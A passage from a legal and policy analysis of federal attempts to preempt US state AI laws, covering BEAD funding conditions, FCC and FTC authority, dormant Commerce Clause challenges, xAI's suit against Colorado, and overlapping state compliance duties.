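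If NTIA adopts the condition, a coercion claim would probably fail. After its construction award, California has about $440 million of its original allocation of roughly $1.86 billion left to lose, which is 0.14 percent of the state's annual budget. A better objection is that Congress never set this condition. At the June hearing, Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, told Roth that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI".

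The Constitution gives the spending power to Congress, so an agency may attach only the funding conditions that a statute allows. Unlike with a commandeering claim, a state can win on this separation-of-powers ground even if the sum is trivial and it could easily refuse the money. Congress could fix the problem by enacting the condition itself, whereas it could not fix commandeering that way, because no statute can authorize a command to state legislatures. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled against Trump's earlier order to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement, because Congress had not authorized the withholding.

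The administration's best reply is that the 2021 broadband law lets NTIA approve other uses of leftover money that serve the program's goals. This may be why the order requires the notice to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband construction. But the power to approve uses of the money does not obviously let NTIA exclude states because of unrelated laws. Congress also distributed BEAD money by a formula based largely on how many places lacked service.

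NTIA has already attached a similar condition to BEAD, though it concerns broadband law rather than AI. NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees Protect Your Rights* (2026) explains that each state, by signing the grant terms, promises not to enforce rate regulation or net neutrality rules against companies that receive the money. Dayen reports that the promise lasts 14 years and covers a company's other broadband service in the state as well as its subsidized projects. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that California accepted its award in early November but said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law. NTIA can argue that price controls affect whether a subsidized network survives, but it would have more trouble making that argument about a law on chatbots.

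Trump also told every agency to review its discretionary grants, where officials have some choice over who gets the money. Agencies are to decide whether they may require states, as a condition of those grants, not to enact conflicting AI laws. A state that already has such a law could instead sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while it receives the grant. The order sets no deadline for the review and does not require agencies to publish the results, so outsiders may learn of a condition only when it appears in a grant's terms. Whether a condition is legal would depend on the statute behind the grant.

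### The FCC and the call for legislation

The order gives the FCC 90 days after Commerce publishes its list to open a proceeding on a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. If Commerce has not published the list, the 90 days have not begun.

The FCC may lack the power to write such a standard. Congress gave it authority over communications by wire and radio, and an AI model is not a communications network merely because people reach it over the internet. TechFreedom (2025), a technology policy group that wants Congress to preempt intrusive state AI laws, argued that courts would not uphold FCC preemption of laws that do not directly affect communications networks. A 2019 appeals court decision supports this view. The court held that the FCC could not impose a blanket ban on state net neutrality rules after giving up most of its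 authority over broadband providers.

The order also required Trump's advisers to draft a law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws, and the White House released its framework in March 2026. The order barred the advisers from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on states' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposed legislation, so the order does not stop the Task Force from suing over a child-safety law or Commerce from listing one.

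### Whether obeying a state law can be deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs". It issued a proposal on July 1, 2026, more than three months late. The ban comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which does not expressly preempt state law, so the FTC relies on implied preemption.

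The FTC reasons that AI companies lead customers to expect accurate and objective answers, so a company may deceive them if it steers its system toward an undisclosed ideological goal. This holds even if the company is trying to comply with state law, according to the passage reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The FTC concludes that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

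*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from a Washington privacy group, objects that only Congress can preempt state AI laws and that it has repeatedly declined to. This is right about the FTC's policy statement, which tells companies how the agency intends to enforce the law and which courts are free to disagree with. But the objection is too broad as a rule. Section 5 is an act of Congress, and a state law that actually conflicted with it would give way without any action by the FTC. The FTC can also write binding rules against deceptive practices under the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975, which requires a slow procedure with public hearings. Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by TechFreedom, argues that only a rule made this way could have the effects the FTC claims.

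A larger problem with the FTC's argument is that its own proposal offers companies a way to comply with both laws. A company may be able to avoid deceiving anyone by clearly disclosing that its system puts other goals ahead of what users would expect. The generic drug maker in the Supreme Court's 2013 case had no such option. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group generally skeptical of regulation, told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey the FTC Act as well. Disclosure also serves Section 5's purpose of keeping businesses honest with their customers, which would undercut an alternative argument that state AI laws obstruct that purpose.

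EPIC also argues that complying with these state laws is not deceptive. That seems right for most of them, since many require companies to tell people more about how they use AI. The original Colorado act is a harder case because it required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions such as hiring and lending. A lender could have met that duty by testing its system and removing a faulty input, which might make the results more accurate. But if two groups repaid loans at different rates, the lender might have felt pressure to adjust an accurate prediction. The FTC's worry has some basis in that situation, although the lender would deceive customers only if it misled them about the adjustment. Colorado's replacement law, signed on May 14, relies mainly on notices to consumers, so the FTC's main example was already much weaker when the proposal came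 out.

EPIC worries that the statement will discourage companies from obeying state laws, whatever its legal force. A company might fear a federal deception case if it complies and a state penalty if it does not. The FTC would have little precedent for such a case. TechFreedom (2026) found that none of the agency's earlier AI consumer-protection cases appeared to have produced a decision on the merits. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November, but a company that a state sues under an AI law can already raise Section 5 as a defense, and a judge would then have to decide whether the two laws conflict.

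## Whether state AI laws burden the national market

Courts can strike down a state AI law even when Congress and federal agencies have not acted on the subject. The Supreme Court reads the Commerce Clause as limiting the states as well as empowering Congress, and this unwritten limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause. The anti-commandeering rule gives a state no defense against it, because a judge who applies the limit is enforcing the Constitution, not an order from Congress. Congress can, however, pass a statute allowing states to burden commerce in ways the courts would otherwise forbid.

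### What the dormant Commerce Clause forbids

The clearest violation is discrimination against out-of-state businesses. In 2005 the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law that let in-state wineries ship to customers' homes but barred out-of-state wineries from doing so. State AI laws rarely discriminate this way. California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco. Because so many of these developers are based in California, the law falls mostly on the state's own industry.

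A state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still be struck down if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The Supreme Court set this test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona required growers to pack their cantaloupes in the state so that the crates would show where the fruit came from. The Court ruled for a grower that already had a packing plant nearby in California and would have had to spend about $200,000 to build another in Arizona.

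Courts have also asked whether a state law in practice controls conduct in other states. In 1997, a federal judge blocked a New York law on online sexual material partly because it did. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* explains that the decision assumed publishers could not tell which readers were in New York, so they would have had to change their sites for the whole country to satisfy one state.

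*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) greatly narrowed this last objection. California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. California buys about 13 percent of the country's pork and produces almost none, so the cost of rebuilding barns fell on farmers in states such as Iowa. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls business in other states. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Gorsuch explained that the older cases the producers relied on had involved laws favoring local businesses. His opinion left room to challenge state laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state.

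The producers also lost under *Pike*, but only five to four, and the five disagreed about why. Four of them found that the producers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Justice Barrett thought they had, but concluded that a judge could not weigh economic costs against Californians' moral objection to cruelty. The four dissenters would have let the *Pike* claim proceed. So five justices thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden, and six still accepted that courts may weigh a law's burdens on commerce against its benefits. An AI company with good evidence of its costs might therefore do better than the pork producers did, particularly against a law that promotes safety rather than morals.

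### Developers based in other states

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will apply to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Many of them are based in California. *The Obstruction Doctrine* (Frazier 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the act is unconstitutional. Frazier concedes that *Pork Producers* made the dormant Commerce Clause less reliable for challenging state laws, and proposes a broader principle drawn from a 1925 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis. In that case, Washington State had refused to let a man run buses between Seattle and Portland because it thought the route already had enough transport, and the Court ruled for him. Frazier reads the opinion as forbidding states to close off national markets, fragment subjects that need one national rule, or hinder established federal projects.

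Frazier believes the RAISE Act fragments regulation of a subject that needs one rule. The main precedent is *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945), in which the Court struck down Arizona's limit of 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars per train. Freight trains elsewhere often had more than 125 cars, so railroads had to break them up before entering Arizona and reassemble them after leaving. Frazier fears that the strictest state will likewise set the rules for AI nationwide, since a developer cannot train one model to satisfy every state's demands.

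That objection is serious when a law dictates how to build a model, but the duties Frazier lists for the RAISE Act are to publish safety protocols, answer to a new state office and report incidents within 72 hours. A developer can do all of these in New York while obeying California's law, whereas a railroad could not run the same train at two lengths. The objection has more force against California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers, wherever they worked, to be able to shut down their models and to assess risks before release.

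Frazier responds to the charge that the theory merely renames the old doctrine by arguing that *Pork Producers* left intact the cases on market access and national uniformity. This is partly right, since Gorsuch treated the cases on state rules for trains and trucks as a separate line. A court would then have to decide whether AI models are more like trains and trucks or ordinary goods such as pork. Frazier considers the internet and the power grid the modern equivalent of railroads, but admits that each part of the theory rests on only a few cases.

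The Harvard Law Review essay replies that online companies can now tailor their services to each state. They can locate users, verify ages and switch features on or off, so they can comply with one state's law without changing the product everywhere. The essay cites *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-check requirement for pornography sites and noted how much the internet had changed since the 1990s. But *Paxton* was a free-speech case, so its relevance to interstate commerce is an inference.

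Tailoring a product to one state is also easier under some laws than others. A company can show a warning only to users in Colorado, but it can hardly train a separate frontier model for them. A state rule that changed training would therefore affect users everywhere unless the developer left the state. California's and New York's frontier laws mostly avoid this problem by requiring disclosure, which doesn't change the model. Even a rule that changed training would not be invalid for that reason alone after *Pork Producers*, where pig farmers faced much the same choice.

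### xAI's suit against Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI Act gave the courts their best chance so far to decide whether state AI laws burden the national market. The act required reasonable care to guard against discrimination. Developers had to disclose how they trained covered systems and what risks those systems posed, and businesses using the systems had to assess their impact and notify consumers. xAI sued on April 9, 2026. The company claimed that the act was too vague and violated free speech, equal protection and the Commerce Clause (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

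xAI objected under the Commerce Clause that the act covered any system affecting even one Colorado resident, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. xAI is a Nevada company based in California. If a Colorado bank used its model to judge Colorado borrowers, the state would have an obvious interest, and *Pork Producers* would make xAI's claim difficult. xAI would have a better argument if Colorado tried to regulate a decision made entirely in another state about someone who had since moved to Denver.

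The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, but only to argue that the act violated equal protection. It objected that the act made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups, which it said pushed them to discriminate, and that the act exempted some efforts to increase diversity. Cooper and colleagues note that the department's complaint did not mention effects on other states, although the December 2025 order had told the AI Litigation Task Force to consider Commerce Clause claims. The reason is probably procedural, since Rocky Mountain Voice, a local news site, reports that the department relied on a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that gives it a right to intervene in certain equal protection cases. The omission is therefore weak evidence of how strong the department thinks the Commerce Clause argument is.

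No judge has ruled on either argument. On April 27, at both sides' request, *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) paused the case and barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the act, or any replacement passed that session, until 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction. The state repealed and replaced the act on May 14. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the new law, SB 26-189, drops many of the provisions xAI had attacked and may leave the court with little to decide. The case is still open, and xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to ask for an injunction. The state was still holding hearings on draft rules in late October.

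xAI's other suits have not settled the matter either. A federal court refused to block California's law on disclosing training data, and xAI appealed. In Minnesota, xAI challenged a ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs, but only on free-speech grounds. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports that the Justice Department warned the court that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The judge refused an injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, and did not discuss whether the law was constitutional, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The nearest thing to a relevant ruling concerns medicines. Law360's *Colo. Exits Pharma Group's Challenge Of Drug Discount Law* reports that a Colorado federal court dismissed a claim that a state drug-pricing law controlled business beyond the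 state's borders.

### One developer under three state laws

A state AI law can be constitutional and still be a poor way to regulate a national industry. Critics complain of a patchwork, in which one company must follow differing state laws at the same time. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are a good test of this complaint because the same few companies will have to obey all three.

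Suppose that on March 1, 2028, a developer discovers a serious safety incident covered by both California and New York law. The RAISE Act requires a report to New York within 72 hours, and SB 53 requires one to California within 15 days. The developer could meet both deadlines by sending both reports by March 4. It would need two forms and probably two sets of lawyers, since the laws' definitions may not match exactly, but it could base its published safety plans for both states on the same internal document. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit starting in 2028, which neither of the other two laws requires.

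Most of the extra cost probably comes from that audit, which would be just as expensive if Congress required it nationwide. That cost is therefore due to strict regulation rather than to differences between state laws. A single federal law would save the company only the duplicated work, such as the second report. The moratorium would have saved it the cost of both the audit and the duplicated work, but only by removing the safety duties as well. SB 53 could also reduce the duplication, because it allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting.

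There seems to be no public estimate of the three laws' combined cost. Large developers had published safety policies before any state required them to, so publishing one should be cheap for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the main duties in California and New York. There is also little evidence of what other AI laws cost. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its new rules would cost businesses. California's privacy agency put the first-year cost of its own rules on automated decisions at about $3.5 billion, and at about $1.2 billion after it narrowed them in 2025, but both figures include cybersecurity audits and other duties that have little to do with AI.

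The number of AI bills is a poor measure of what state laws cost developers. Supporters of preemption often cite the more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, but the National Conference of State Legislatures counted only about 100 measures that states adopted that year. Most bills fail, and legislators often introduce the same one in both chambers. Many of those that pass set up study groups, govern a state's own agencies or punish people who make deepfakes, so they impose no new duties on developers.

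### Where the patchwork is real

The complaint is more convincing for ordinary businesses that use AI. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's replacement law with California's rules on automated decisions, both of which take effect on January 1, 2027. Colorado's law applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits, while California's rules cover only businesses above certain size or data thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue.

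An employer with offices in Denver and Los Angeles might use software to score job applicants. If a recruiter understands the scores, reads the rest of each application and is free to disagree, there is enough human involvement to put the software outside California's rules. Colorado's law still applies if the score has more than a trivial influence on the outcome. The employer must then give notice that it uses such a tool, explain the tool's role to applicants it rejects, and let them correct wrong personal data.

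If the employer later lets the software decide on its own, California's rules may apply as well. They require a more detailed notice in advance, and businesses must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human, with some exceptions for hiring. Neither state's law is stricter in every respect, so the employer cannot satisfy both by following one, whereas a frontier developer nearly can with its incident reports. Yet H.R. 9925, the narrower bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would preempt state rules for frontier developers, which on this evidence already mostly agree, and leave rules for businesses that use AI to the states.

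Defenders of state laws also often quote Brandeis, who wrote in a 1932 dissent that a state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". The frontier laws fit this description only in part. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, presented the RAISE Act as building on California's framework. The similarity keeps the patchwork small, but it also means that the two states are testing much the same idea. Illinois's audits are a real experiment, and other states can watch whether they find anything useful. But the effects would reach beyond Illinois, because an audit that delays a model's release would make people in every state wait, and one that makes the model safer would benefit them all.

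Colorado shows another weakness of the laboratory argument. The state passed the first broad American law on AI discrimination, delayed it and then replaced it before it took effect. Other legislatures could learn that the law was unpopular with industry, but not whether it would have reduced discrimination.

### Who wants a national rule, and on what terms

The large AI companies have mostly asked for federal law to replace state law, but they differ on what should come first. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the White House shield companies from state AI laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. By August it was making a milder request, asking California to treat companies as compliant if they followed comparable federal or European commitments. Google also told the White House in 2025 that it wanted a national framework for frontier models instead of differing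 state rules. Meta turned to state elections that year, funding a political group whose spokesman warned of "inconsistent regulations".

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI investments, supported the moratorium in 2025. That December it proposed a federal framework that included child protection and a national transparency standard for AI models. Under this framework, Congress would govern how companies develop models, and states would punish harmful uses. The firm had argued that some state AI laws violate the dormant Commerce Clause. The trade group NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, made a similar argument in support of xAI's suit, warning of a "fractured regulatory morass".

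Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ten-year ban too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. The company endorsed SB 53 that September but said it still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws. In August 2024 it had said only that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

 

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety advocacy group, also fought the moratorium while calling for federal safeguards. Like Anthropic, it objected to removing state laws without replacing them. A federal law with strong enough duties could satisfy both, even if it displaced some state rules.

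State officials have divided less by party than members of Congress usually do. Forty attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium, complaining in a letter that it offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop it. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported it. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was among the forty who opposed it, although he and Polis had both criticized Colorado's own act and warned of a "state-by-state patchwork". ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the President's warning.

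Conservative and libertarian think tanks disagree with each other too. The Heritage Foundation has been more willing to defend state laws, especially those protecting children, while R Street has favored a pause on state rules so that Congress can write national ones. Frazier's paper for Cato goes further in accepting that there will be "no rule at all" if a court strikes down a state law and Congress has no power to act.

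Some opponents would reject even a well-designed federal replacement if it stopped states from going further. The National Conference of State Legislatures objects to preemption on federalism grounds, and EPIC defends states' ability to protect their residents. These groups can accept floor preemption but not a ceiling, which would also displace stricter state laws. Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation would base their decision more on how much the federal law required of AI companies.
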